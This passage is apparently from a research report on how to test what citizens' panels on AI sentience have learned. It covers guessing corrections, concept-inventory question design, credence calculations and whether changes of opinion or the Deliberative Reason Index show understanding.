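| Never knew | 30 | 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 53.3 |
| Learned | 0 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Knew all along | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

On these assumptions, 6.7% of people knew the answer at the start and 46.7% knew it at the end, so the true gain is 40 points instead of 30. (Dividing the raw gain by 1 − *g* gives the same result.) The correction makes the briefing look more effective, but it also makes the panel look less informed, because fewer than half knew the answer on the last day even though 60% got it right.

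When Cor and Sood applied their method to deliberative polls, estimates of learning came out about 13% higher, but the effect varied a lot from poll to poll. The estimated gain rose from 28.4 to 43.9 points in Australia and from 9.1 to 19.3 in the 1996 American poll, but fell by about a point in Michigan and in a Bulgarian poll. Estimates can fall when people stop saying "don't know" and start guessing.

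The assumption that nobody forgets is reasonable for a quiz about the monarchy before and after a weekend. It is less safe for a citizens' jury, which takes several weeks, and for a briefing that might leave people more confused. A panelist could arrive with a correct idea of higher-order theories from a podcast, hear four experts contradict one another, and leave with the theories mixed up. If this happened to five of the ten people who went from right to wrong, then only the other five were lucky guessers, *g* falls to about 0.14, and the true net gain is 35 points. If it happened to all ten, there is no evidence of guessing and the gain is 30 points, as it was before the correction. The quiz answers are compatible with all of these possibilities, so we can't tell from them which is correct.

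### Who learns most?

Correcting for guesses also changes how much different groups appear to learn. In Cor and Sood's data, the correction eliminated the gap between men and women in how much they learned and halved the gap in what they knew beforehand.

These results make sense if men and women differ in how readily they guess. If two people know equally little, the one who guesses will outscore the one who admits to not knowing. *A matter of content* concludes more broadly that the usual methods in large political surveys exaggerate men's knowledge relative to women's.

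Taking part in Europolis seems to have increased knowledge, especially among women. Fraile (2014), in *Does deliberation contribute to decreasing the gender gap in knowledge?*, found this by comparing the change in participants' scores with the change in non-participants' scores. She suggests that women gained both information and the confidence to answer factual questions. That confidence complicates the measurement, because if a woman who used to say "don't know" now gives an answer she half remembers, her score may rise by more than her knowledge has.

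Other differences appear to be modest, at least among people who only read about a panel's work. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (2025) used survey experiments on 13 real panels, with more than 10,000 respondents, and found that voters in many groups learned about equally well. Gains were slightly smaller for racial and ethnic minorities and for people in some income brackets, and differences in prior knowledge did not explain this. The finding somewhat eases the worry that outsiders can't follow a panel's reasons, but it is weak evidence about panelists, who attend the briefing and debate it.

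It matters who learns because the best-informed people have a disproportionate influence on the result. *Deliberation and Learning*, by Luskin and Fishkin, cites evidence from earlier polls that those who know most at the end often account for a disproportionate part of the overall change in opinion. If the best-informed members of a sentience panel were mostly people who had arrived with a technical education, the panel's average score would not show this, even though they might have strongly influenced the verdict.

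### Half-knowing a theory

The assumption that nobody has partial knowledge is acceptable for some deliberative poll questions. For example, a person mostly either knows who is next in line to the throne or doesn't. The assumption is doubtful for a question about the share of electricity that comes from a nuclear plant, because someone may know that the share is large without knowing the figure. It is very hard to believe for questions about theories of consciousness.

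A quiz might ask what makes information conscious according to global workspace theory and offer four answers: the system broadcasts it widely, the system represents itself as having it, the system's parts physically affect one another in the right way, or living tissue carries it. A panelist may remember only that this was one of the theories on which an ordinary computer could be conscious. She can rule out the last two answers, which belong to integrated information theory and biological naturalism, but she has to guess between the first two. She has learned something relevant to AI, but she still can't tell global workspace theory from a higher-order theory.

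Suppose all 120 members of a panel are like her. Before the briefing, they guess at random among the four options, and 30 are right. Afterwards, each of them rules out two wrong options and guesses again at random between the other two, and 60 are right. On average, 45 people will be wrong both times, 45 will go from wrong to right, 15 will go from right to wrong, and 15 will be right both times.

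Cor and Sood's method gives a guessing rate of 25% for these answers, since 15/45 is again one third. It then implies that 80 people never knew the answer and 40 learned it, when in fact nobody learned it. The method fits the data perfectly because the numbers would be exactly the same if a third of the panel had mastered the point and the rest had learned nothing.

Cor and Sood also considered partial knowledge, but they worried that their method might miss some of it. They reasoned that a question with two options should capture all partial learning, because anyone who comes to think the right answer more likely than not will choose it. If questions with more options missed a lot of this learning, the correction should have changed how the two types compared. They compared 51 questions with two options to 124 with more. The questions with more options showed 6.0 points more learning before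 the correction and 6.7 after it, so they found no sign of a problem. This is some reassurance that their method doesn't overlook partial knowledge, but it doesn't show that the people the method counts as knowing an answer know it fully.

The two imaginary panels would differ a great deal in practice. In one, 40 people could explain to the others what a workspace is and correct an expert's careless summary. In the other, nobody could, and small-group discussion would not help much because every member would have the same gap. Researchers could tell the panels apart by asking people to cross out the options they are sure are wrong before choosing one, or to rate their confidence in each answer.

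## What should a test on consciousness and AI sentience ask?

A test needs an answer key, and nobody knows whether AI systems are sentient, which is the question a sentience panel most wants answered. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) argues that science cannot currently settle whether AI systems can have subjective experience, partly because researchers are still unsure about some human cases, such as patients with disorders of consciousness. If a test asked "Is this chatbot sentient?", whoever marked it would have to take a side, and panelists who disagreed would lose marks.

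A test can ask about theories of consciousness. Those questions have answers now, even if nobody ever finds out what a particular machine feels. Two specialists who disagree about whether global workspace theory is true can still agree about what it implies for that machine, what evidence would count against the theory, and where it differs from integrated information theory.

### Knowing a theory without believing it

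American surveys show how much the wording matters. In 2012 the General Social Survey asked half its respondents whether it was true that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. The other half got the same statement with "according to the theory of evolution" in front of it. NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014* reports that 48% answered "true" to the plain statement and 72% to the longer one. When the survey added "according to astronomers" to a statement about the big bang, the share answering "true" rose from 39% to 60%.

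Many people apparently knew what the theory said but didn't believe it, and the plain statement made them look ignorant. The National Science Board, which oversees the main US science funding agency, had already dropped both topics from its 2010 report on public knowledge. According to Physics Today's *A fresh look required for S&T indicators survey* (2010), its officials considered the questions "flawed indicators of scientific knowledge". (The board later admitted that leaving them out was a mistake.)

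But the longer wording can give the answer away. Someone who knows nothing about evolution might guess from the theory's name that it says species change. The National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) found that answers to the longer big bang question were more closely related to people's understanding of science than answers to the original, but the evidence for the evolution question was unclear. A sentience quiz should therefore say "according to global workspace theory", but the correct answer shouldn't contain the word "workspace".

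### What physics teachers found

Physics teachers have long had students who pass exams without understanding the subject. One of their tools for this problem is the concept inventory, which *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* (2015) describes as a multiple-choice test in which each question has one correct answer and the wrong answers usually come from common student misconceptions.

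The Force Concept Inventory covers basic ideas about force and motion and requires no calculation. *Observations on teaching first-year physics* describes one question in which a truck collides with a small car, and students compare the forces they exert on each other. The forces are equal, by Newton's third law, but students typically answer that the truck exerts more. A student can recite the third law and still get this wrong.

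Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992), in *Force Concept Inventory*, reported results from more than 2,000 students. The average score rose from 27% before the course to 48% after it in ordinary high school classes in Arizona, and from 52% to 63% in the standard course at Arizona State University. Students with only moderate scores could still get good grades, because many exam problems only required them to put numbers into the right equation. Hestenes also interviewed 16 students starting a graduate mechanics course, and three of them did not understand Newton's third law. *Polarising questions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2021) found that misconceptions persisted among life sciences students in their third semester of physics at the University of Johannesburg.

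Better teaching can help a lot. A teacher named Wells designed his course around these misconceptions, and his honors class went from 42% to 78%, while honors classes elsewhere in Arizona went from 33% to 56%.

Physicists' test designs probably carry over to consciousness better than their results do. The results come from courses that last for months, where all the teachers accept Newton's laws as the right answer for trucks and cars. The designs carry over because people arrive at a panel with everyday beliefs about minds, just as physics students arrive with everyday beliefs about motion. A panelist could learn the sentence about broadcasting and still judge machines by how well they talk.

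Hestenes and colleagues found wrong answers more informative than right ones, because a wrong answer usually reflected a belief the student really held, while students fairly often chose right answers for bad reasons. They therefore treated any score below about 80% as an upper limit on what a student understood. A panel that averages 60% on a similar test may understand rather less than 60% of the material.

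### Where people start

A test on AI sentience needs wrong answers that people believe. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* is a useful source of them. It surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Each person saw one of three words (consciousness, sentience or agency) and chose which of eight capacities are needed for it.

Only about half of the people who saw "consciousness" or "sentience" chose subjective experience, though all of them should have under the definitions a panel would use. For consciousness, 51% of the public and 53% of the researchers chose it, and for sentience, 49% and 55% did. Many more of the public chose self-awareness, 88% for consciousness and 83% for sentience.

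The survey paper suggests three possible reasons. People may mean something different by these words than philosophers do, the survey's brief definition of subjective experience may have been unclear, or respondents may not have thought carefully. The public chose subjective experience almost as often for agency (45%), which makes careless answering or an unclear definition look likely, though it doesn't rule out a difference in meaning. In any case, a panel's organizers can't assume that members share their vocabulary at the start.

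The survey suggests a recall question: "In the sense used in the briefing, what does it mean to call an AI system sentient?"

| Answer | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|
| Some of its experiences feel good or bad to it (correct) | The panelist remembers the definition |
| It is aware of itself as an individual | A common everyday belief has survived the briefing |
| It has experiences, whether or not any feel good or bad | The panelist has confused sentience with consciousness |
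| It can achieve its goals in many different settings | The panelist has confused sentience with intelligence |

### Telling theories apart and using them

A discrimination question should be about a point on which the theories differ. For example, a test could include this question: "Engineers move an AI's programs, unchanged, onto chips with a very different physical layout. An expert says the system was not conscious before but might be now. Which theory is the expert most likely relying on?"

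| Answer | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|
| Integrated information theory (correct) | The panelist knows that this theory depends on how a system's parts physically affect one another |
| Global workspace theory | The panelist may associate a new layout with broadcasting, and has overlooked that the programs still do the same things |
| A higher-order theory | The panelist may think that new chips bring new self-monitoring |
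| Biological naturalism | The panelist remembers that hardware matters to some theorists, but has confused its layout with being alive |

Another question could test whether panelists understand the dispute over whether consciousness requires a living body. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) calls the two sides "substrate neutrality" and "biological essentialism". The question could describe two experts who agree about everything an AI's programs do but disagree about whether the AI could be conscious, and ask what might explain their disagreement. A panelist who answers that one of them must think the AI is more intelligent has not understood the dispute.

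An application question needs a case that the briefing didn't cover, for example: "A farm's AI has separate programs for its cameras, feeding, milking and speech. The camera program detects a sick cow. According to global workspace theory, what would do most to make that information a candidate for being conscious?"

| Answer | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|
| It wins a competition with other information and reaches all the programs (correct) | The panelist can use the theory on a new system |
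| The system keeps track of the fact that it is detecting a sick cow | The panelist has applied a higher-order theory |
| The speech program says "I'm worried about that cow" | The panelist is judging the system by how it talks |
| The camera program recognizes sick cows more reliably than a vet | The panelist is judging the system by how skilled it is |

The word "candidate" leaves room for any further conditions that a supporter of the theory might add.

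Panelists should also know what would count against a theory. A test could ask which finding would count most against global workspace theory, and the correct answer might be good evidence that a patient consciously heard a tone that her brain never broadcast. One wrong answer could be that a chatbot without a workspace writes fluently. A panelist who chooses it has assumed that fluent writing requires consciousness, which isn't part of the theory. Another wrong answer could be that the brain broadcasts less in dreamless sleep, which would fit the theory.

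The question has to stipulate that the evidence about the tone is good, because such evidence would be hard to get. Researchers usually find out what patients hear by asking them, and a patient can't mention the tone unless the information has reached the parts of her brain that control speech.

### When a chatbot says it is in pain

Many panelists may think the best way to find out whether an AI can suffer is to ask it. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 48% of the public said the AI system's own opinion would be very or extremely important in deciding whether it had subjective experience, compared with 34% of AI researchers.

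A test could ask: "A chatbot that learned from a huge amount of human writing says 'I am in pain'. What is the best reason to treat this statement, on its own, as weak evidence that the chatbot is in pain?"

| Answer | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|
| It might well produce the sentence whether or not it was in pain (correct) | The panelist understands what makes evidence weak |
| Computers cannot feel anything | The panelist has treated a disputed view as settled |
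| The chatbot may be lying | The panelist is treating it as a human witness with something to hide |
| There is none, because we believe people who say this | The panelist has overlooked how chatbots learn to talk |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons for discounting a model's statements about its own consciousness. Companies train these models on text full of people describing their feelings, and the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious or one that denies it. Birch calls this the gaming problem. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers prompted GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own focusing. The models then tended to report subjective experience, but they almost always denied it under the control conditions.

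People sympathetic to the idea of conscious machines might accept this answer key too. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) discusses how its authors would know if an AI system they are developing became conscious. They don't want to rely on verbal reports, noting that a chatbot's could easily come from its training.

A chatbot's statement that it is in pain can be weak evidence that it is. Suppose a panelist's credence that the chatbot is in pain is 10% before it says anything. She thinks there is a 90% chance it would say "I am in pain" if it were, and an 80% chance if it weren't. In 1,000 such cases, the chatbot would be in pain in 100 and would say so in 90 of them. It would not be in pain in the other 900, but would say it was in 720. It would therefore be in pain in 90 of the 810 cases in which it says "I am in pain", or about 11%, so the statement should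 raise her credence by only about one percentage point.

How much the statement should raise her credence depends heavily on how often a chatbot that felt nothing would make it. If that happened only 1% of the time, there would be nine false reports and 90 true ones, and her credence should rise to about 91%.

A chatbot might also say "I have no feelings" whether or not it had any. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which tested 115 models, argues that companies train their models to deny being conscious. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) examined the training of two families of models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The standard denial was almost absent from the huge body of text the models learned from first, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that came later. A test could usefully give half the panel a version of the question in which the chatbot denies being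 in pain. If people discount the claims but trust the denials, they have probably learned a conclusion about chatbots without learning the reason for it.

The answer key might also need updating one day. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions a proposal to train models to report accurately on their own workings, using questions whose answers researchers can check. This training might make the models' other self-reports more informative, though according to the paper, the field is still far from that.

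### A key that rivals accept

In *Development and Validation of Instruments to Measure Learning of Expert-Like Thinking*, Adams and Wieman (2010) explain how to build a concept inventory. They recommend interviewing six to ten experts to find out which ideas matter, and dropping any idea that doesn't come up consistently. Once the questions are written, every expert must agree that the answer marked correct is right and the others are wrong.

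The reviewers of a test on consciousness should include supporters of every theory it covers, and each of them should review every question. A supporter of integrated information theory, for example, would judge whether the answer key describes global workspace theory fairly, not whether that theory is true. The organizers keep a question only if all the reviewers accept its answer key.

Rewriting a question will settle some objections. Suppose that in a first draft of the farm question, the information reached all the programs. A supporter of global workspace theory might object that this left out the competition for the workspace, and the organizers could add it.

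According to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a team of experts compared AI systems with six theories and found no strong candidate for consciousness, but other philosophers argue that some existing AI agents may already qualify if global workspace theory is correct. The organizers would therefore have to drop any question about whether those agents meet the theory's conditions. They could instead ask whether specialists agree about it, since everyone could accept that they don't. They would probably also have to drop a question if its answer key said that no experiment could show whether consciousness requires living material, since Klatzmann and Doerig's argument for this rests on an assumption that other theorists could reject.

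If every reviewer has a veto, someone might block a fair question because the correct answer makes a favorite theory look strange. Proponents of integrated information theory accept its odd conclusion about simulated brains, but other theorists may be more defensive about their own theories. The organizers could ask for a written reason for each veto and publish the dropped questions.

Next, the test writers should try the test on experts and on people who have had no briefing. Experts should score near the top. If specialists in a theory get a question about that theory wrong, the question is probably flawed. If they get a question about a rival theory wrong, they may not know that theory well. People who have had no briefing should score near chance, which is 25% for questions with four options. If 70% of them get a question right, they can probably answer it by common sense, or the wording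 reveals the answer.

A score well below chance is not necessarily a problem. Adams and Wieman expect some wrong answers to be so tempting that beginners do worse than if they guessed at random. This could easily happen with the recall question about sentience, because many people associate the word with self-awareness.

Experts are bad at predicting how beginners will read a question. In an example from Adams and Wieman, every expert thought a genetics question was clear, but interviews showed that students could find the correct answer without reasoning about genetics. Adams and Wieman recommend 20 to 40 interviews in which people think aloud as they take the test. The interviewer can remind them to keep talking but must not ask why they chose an answer, because explaining their thinking tends to improve it. Adams and Wieman also advise taking the wrong answer options from learners' own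 words wherever possible. For instance, they found that many students who were not studying science pictured an electric field as something like a field of grass, which physicists would not have thought of.

All this takes roughly half a year of a skilled researcher's time, usually spread over one or two years. A panel's organizers couldn't do it in the month before the first meeting, but several panels could share one test if the questions stayed private. Hestenes and colleagues warn that students can memorize the answers to an inventory, so the people who give the briefing shouldn't teach the farm question. These tests measure how well a group has learned and have only 20 to 30 questions, so a low score wouldn't justify removing anyone from a panel.

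### A question about credences

A panelist may understand each theory and still not know what to conclude when she is unsure which one is right. This question tests whether she can combine them into one estimate: "Three theories have credences of 20%, 30% and 50%. If the first is right, there is a 60% chance that a certain AI is sentient. If the second is right, the chance is 10%, and if the third is right, it is 0%. How likely is it that the AI is sentient?"

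The answer is 15%. Each theory contributes its credence multiplied by the chance of sentience if it is right:

| Theory | Credence | Chance of sentience if right | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Second | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Third | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 15% |

It may help to imagine 100 equally likely possibilities. The first theory is right in 20 of them, and the AI is sentient in 12 of those. The second is right in 30, and the AI is sentient in three. The third is right in the other 50, and the AI is sentient in none. In total, the AI is sentient in 15 of the 100 possibilities.

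A panelist who answers 60% has treated the first theory as certain. One who answers 0% has done the same with the favorite, even though its credence of 50% makes it as likely to be wrong as right. One who answers 23% has averaged 60, 10 and 0 without weighting them by the credences. Panelists could use a calculator, since the test is about the method, and they may need some training in probability first.

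Rival theorists should find this answer key easy to accept, because they can agree on what follows from the figures without agreeing with any of them. But a panel that used such a calculation in its verdict would also need to know what the calculation leaves out.

The credences add up to 100%, so the calculation assumes that one of the three theories is right. If the panel sets aside 10% for theories that aren't on the list and shrinks the other credences in proportion, the three theories contribute 13.5%. The total could then be anything from 13.5% to 23.5%, depending on what the missing theories imply about the AI.

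The credences are also open to doubt, because nobody can show that any one set of them is correct. If the panel moves ten percentage points from the third theory to the first, the answer rises from 15% to 21%, and if it moves ten points the other way, the answer falls to 9%.

The leading theories are about consciousness but the question is about sentience, so the 60% also includes a judgment about whether the AI could feel good or bad if it were conscious. It might combine an 80% chance that the AI is conscious with a 75% chance that it has such feelings if it is conscious. Someone who put the second figure at 25% would get 20% instead of 60%, and the total would fall to 7%.

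A follow-up question can show whether panelists understand the result or have only learned to do the sum. Suppose a second AI has a 15% chance of being sentient under each of the three theories, so its overall chance is also 15%. Then a new experiment convinces everyone that the third theory is wrong. The credences for the other two become 40% and 60%, which doubles the first AI's chance to 30% but leaves the second AI's at 15%.

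## Does a change of opinion show understanding?

A panelist who hears that an experiment has refuted one theory of consciousness should change her estimate of how likely sentience is for some AI systems but not for others. Researchers who study real panels rarely check anything so specific. They usually rely on opinion tracking, which means asking people for their views before and after the briefing and comparing the answers. This method is inexpensive, and researchers don't have to decide which opinions are correct.

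People who track opinions often infer that when participants learn about a subject and their opinions change, the learning caused the change. Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, makes this inference in *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* and cites Fishkin's figures from nine national deliberative polls, in which 72% of 58 measures of policy opinion changed significantly. If a panel's average credence that some AI is sentient rose from 10% to 30% over three weekends, its organizers would be tempted to conclude that learning caused the rise.

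### Crime in Manchester

The first deliberative poll, which *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes in detail, gives the inference some support. The poll brought 301 people from across Britain to Manchester for a weekend in April 1994 to discuss crime. They spent about seven and a half hours on the Saturday talking in small groups and questioning experts, and another three hours on the Sunday, including two hours with members of Parliament.

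Average answers changed significantly on 35 of 52 questions, mostly toward less punishment and more protection for defendants. On a five-point scale, support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, and support for the right to stay silent under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. Large majorities still wanted to bring back the death penalty, so the participants had not become generally lenient on crime.

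The participants had also learned some relevant facts. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%, and the share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%. Someone who heard this and remembered that crime was still rising might wonder whether more prison was the answer, and Luskin and colleagues had the impression that many participants did.

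To test the connection, they grouped most of the policy questions into five topics and compared people's changes of opinion with their final scores on a seven-question quiz. They used final scores instead of gains because they assumed that people who already know a lot also learn the most, even though a short quiz leaves them little room to raise their scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for harsher punishment fell from 0.60 to 0.54. According to their model, someone who began with the same view as the rest of her discussion group would have moved by 0.013 if she got no quiz questions right and by 0.088 if she got all seven right. They found a similar pattern on three other topics. On the fifth, the social causes of crime, opinions changed, but the best-informed people changed theirs no more than anyone else.

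This is evidence for the inference, but it isn't strong. Quiz scores and the distance between people's views and their groups' views together explained only about 8% of the variation in how opinions on punishment changed. Three of the seven quiz questions weren't about crime. One was whether Parliament had about 100 members, and knowing the answer gives no one a reason to want fewer people in prison. The quiz may partly have identified people who follow politics and pay attention. They might grasp a good argument faster than others, but they might also be quicker to notice what the rest of the room thinks and go along with it. The study also had no comparison group, although Luskin and colleagues saw nothing in the news that could easily explain the changes.

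They also looked for signs that people were just conforming to their groups. Across 20 small groups and five topics, members' opinions became more alike in 53 of the 100 cases and less alike in the other 47. On average, moving from the group with the lowest initial support for a policy to the one with the highest would have shifted a person's opinion by only about 4% of the scale. *Deliberative Distortions?* later examined 2,601 such cases from 21 deliberative polls and found no routine or strong tendency for groups to become more alike, become more extreme or adopt the views of their socially advantaged members.

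That is reassuring about deliberative polls, but it might not apply to a citizens' panel. Members of a panel on AI sentience would have more reason to conform, because they would spend several weekends together and then have to produce a joint verdict.

### Five explanations in Brussels

Sanders looked for the causes of opinion change at Europolis, the 2009 EU-wide poll in Brussels. The main topics were immigration and climate change. He had a comparison group that answered the same questions in April and August. The figures below are averages on scales from 0 to 10.

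| Opinion | Participants | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable to immigration | 5.47 to 5.79 | 5.08 to 5.10 |
| Immigration is a serious problem | 5.35 to 5.97 | 5.60 to 5.61 |
| Fight climate change even if it hurts the economy | 5.87 to 6.32 | 5.56 to 5.80 |
| Climate change is a serious problem | 7.53 to 8.26 | 7.49 to 7.62 |
| Favorable to the EU | 4.68 to 4.99 | 4.47 to 4.53 |

The participants changed more than the comparison group on every measure, so something about the event probably affected them. Sanders tested five explanations:

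- **Self-selection.** People who are willing to spend a weekend discussing policy may change their minds more easily than others. Sanders reweighted the participants to match the comparison group in gender, education and interest in politics, and the effect remained.
- **Knowledge.** If learning caused the changes, people whose scores rose most on a six-question quiz should have changed in a consistent direction.
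- **Quality of discussion.** Opinions should have changed more in groups whose members thought the discussion was good.
- **Conformity.** People who began above their group's average should have come down, and people who began below it should have gone up.
- **Persuasion.** People who said that the experts, politicians, briefing papers or informal conversations had clarified their thinking should have changed more than people who found them useless.

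None of these explanations worked. By Sanders's count, the last four gave him 72 chances to find a statistically significant effect, and he found four, when he would have expected three or four by chance. When he used final quiz scores instead of gains, as Luskin and colleagues had done, he got nearly the same results.

Some people in Brussels may still have changed their minds because of something they learned. Six questions make a crude test, and if two people learn the same amount about immigration but one becomes more favorable to it and the other less, an analysis like this one may find no effect of knowledge. Smets and Isernia, who studied the same poll, found that people's predispositions played a large part in how their opinions changed, though that part differed from issue to issue. Still, the poll was better designed than the one in Manchester, and its results don't support inferring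 understanding from a change of opinion.

Sanders suggested that because liberal-minded academics and their collaborators usually organize deliberative polls, participants may absorb some of the organizers' outlook, however neutral the organizers try to be. The participants became more favorable to the EU, for example, although it wasn't one of the two topics. He proposed running otherwise identical events with a different style of presentation to see whether opinions would change differently.

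A panel on AI sentience would be quite vulnerable to this problem. The people most likely to organize one already think AI sentience is worth taking seriously, and members could pick this up from the choice of speakers or from the fact that someone had paid for the event. A comparison group that stays at home wouldn't reveal this influence, because its members experience neither the briefing nor the atmosphere.

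### Change without learning, and learning without change

In 2008, residents of the Hungarian town of Kaposvár discussed unemployment in a deliberative poll, which showed that changes in opinion and quiz scores can differ greatly. *Knowledge Gain and Attitude Change During a Deliberative Poll*, by Herman and Ignácz, compares the answers that 108 participants gave in May, on arrival in June, and at the end of the weekend. On average, they got 2.7 of the nine quiz questions right the first time, 2.8 the second and 3.3 the third. Random guessing among the four options would have given an average of 2.25.

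Their opinions moved much more. On 14 of 24 questions, the average answer shifted by more than about 5% of the scale at some stage. Ten of these shifts happened before the weekend began, when quiz scores had hardly changed. For example, on a seven-point question about whether the government should cut taxes or raise them to pay for services, the average moved 0.8 points toward higher taxes between May and the participants' arrival. Some shifts didn't last. Support for private over state ownership of companies rose by half a point before the weekend and then fell almost all the way back.

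Participants may have learned something from the briefing booklet that the quiz didn't cover. Some of the quiz answers were also hard to find in the booklet's long lists. A national argument about welfare payments was going on at the time too, and Herman and Ignácz had no comparison group to show its influence. Still, anyone who looked only at the opinions would have thought the participants were learning a lot, when their quiz results suggested they were learning next to nothing.

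Herman and Ignácz found a third kind of evidence in people's answers about seven forms of help for the unemployed, such as job training, community work and welfare payments. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that shows which questions people tend to answer in similar ways. In May, the seven forms of help fell into two groups. When people arrived for the weekend, having had the chance to read the booklet, all seven had merged into one group, as if people could no longer tell the policies apart. By the end of the weekend there were three groups, which roughly matched the distinctions that specialists make. Herman and Ignácz consider this the poll's most important result, but it comes from only 108 people and they admit that the method didn't suit all of the data, so it is more of a promising idea than a firm finding. Researchers could look for a similar change on a sentience panel,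 where members who at first give much the same answers about whether an AI is intelligent, conscious and able to suffer might give different answers to each by the end.

Opinions can also change because a speaker gets people to look at a subject in a new way. In Manchester, experts who favored defendants' rights asked participants to imagine that the police had wrongly accused them of a crime. Luskin and colleagues think this may partly explain why support for those rights grew. The request was fair, because anyone might be accused and everyone has some idea of what it would be like. If a speaker asked a sentience panel to imagine being a chatbot that a company was about to delete, the members' credences might well rise. But to imagine this, they would have to assume that there is something it is like to be the chatbot, which is the question they are supposed to be considering. They would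 have changed their minds without learning anything about that question.

Panelists can also learn without changing their opinions. Suppose a panelist arrives with a credence of 5% that a certain AI is sentient, because "it's only a machine". After three weekends she understands all the main theories. She now has a credence of 10% in theories that give the AI an even chance of being sentient, and is sure that it isn't sentient if they are wrong, so her credence that it is sentient is still 5%. She can now say what evidence would change her mind, but tracking her opinion would not reveal that she had learned anything.

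Averages can also hide individual changes of opinion. Average support for the death penalty in Manchester was 3.80 before the weekend and 3.79 after it, but only 58% of participants gave the same answer both times. The others moved in both directions, and their changes nearly canceled out. Some had presumably reconsidered the question. Others may never have had much of an opinion, and would have answered differently the second time even if they had stayed at home.

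### A score without an answer key

The way a person's opinions fit together might show understanding, even if a change of opinion doesn't. *A different take on the deliberative poll* points out that research on deliberative polls had focused almost entirely on how answers to particular questions changed, and had paid little attention to "constraint", roughly how closely a person's opinions on related matters fit together.

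Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, apply a similar idea to whole groups. Their Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures how closely agreement on reasons matches agreement on policies within a group. They don't expect good discussion to end in agreement. A supporter and an opponent of nuclear power might both accept that the choice depends on whether its risks are greater than those of climate change, and disagree only about the answer. Each could then see why the other reached a different conclusion.

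One of their cases was a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland, Australia, whose twelve members considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. Researchers take 20 to 40 statements from public debate on an issue. Each member arranges them from "most agree" to "most disagree", then ranks a few policies. In Queensland, the statements included that erosion from the track was permanently damaging coral reefs and that the track's most important use was for tourism. The policies ranged from paving the road to closing it.

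Next, the researchers compare every member with every other member, which makes 66 pairs for a jury of twelve. For each pair, they calculate one correlation for the statements and another for the policies. A correlation of 1 means two people gave the same pattern of answers, 0 means their answers were unrelated, and −1 means they were opposite.

Suppose two members of a sentience panel, Ana and Ben, rank four policies:

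| Policy | Ana's rank | Ben's rank | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on risky research | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Licenses for AI companies | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Voluntary code of practice | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| No protections | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so with four options the standard rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 8)/60, or 0.2. Ana and Ben don't agree much about policy. But suppose they arranged the statements in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.8.

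The researchers plot each pair as a point on a graph, with agreement on the statements along the bottom and agreement on the policies up the side. If the two correlations are equal, the point lies on a diagonal line. The shortest distance from a point to this line is the difference between the correlations divided by the square root of two. For Ana and Ben, this is (0.8 − 0.2)/1.414, or about 0.42. The index counts this as inconsistency because they share most of their reasons but prefer different policies.

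Two other members, Carla and Dev, have a correlation of 0.3 for both the statements and the policies. Their distance is 0, so they score as perfectly consistent on the index, even though they disagree about a good deal. They disagree about policy about as much as one would expect from their reasons.

The researchers combine the distances for all the pairs into one score for the group. According to *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), the score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every pair is perfectly consistent. Researchers can calculate this index without deciding which reasons are good or which policy is right. That makes it attractive for a subject like AI sentience, where it would take a lot of work to write an answer key that all the experts accept.

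### How groups have scored

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums in Western countries, 17 made up of ordinary citizens and two of people with a direct interest in the issue. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. Taking part raised it by 0.113 on average, which they consider substantial because most groups score between 0 and 1.

The Queensland jury improved much more than that, from −0.07 to 0.49. Before they met, its members agreed more about the rainforest than about what to do with the road. Niemeyer and colleagues blame the public debate, in which both environmentalists and developers had made misleading claims that divided people. By the end, the members' agreement on policies had risen to match their agreement on reasons. This was an extreme case, and a panel on AI sentience probably wouldn't start in the same position, because few people have taken sides on the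 subject yet.

A study in Uppsala, Sweden, provides better evidence that discussion raises the score. Two groups deliberated, while a comparison group only filled in the survey at the same times. Both deliberating groups improved substantially and the comparison group didn't, so people don't seem to become more consistent just by answering the questions twice.

The Uppsala group that improved more had done extra "group building", activities at the start that prepare people to discuss things together. In simple versions, organizers tell members the rules of discussion. In more ambitious ones, members work out their own rules, and this group also had some mindfulness training. Across the 19 forums, group building made more difference than any other feature Niemeyer and colleagues examined. Meeting for more days had no clear benefit by itself.

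Group building mattered most when the issue was complex. Niemeyer and colleagues rated complexity from 1 to 4, according to how many options a group had to consider, how technical the issue was, and whether it was local or international. The improvement tended to be smaller on more complex issues, except in groups that had done the most thorough kinds of group building. AI sentience would rate high on all three criteria. If these results carry over, the organizers of a sentience panel should probably use some of their limited time to let members agree how to talk to one another, even though this would leave less time for subjects like integrated information theory.

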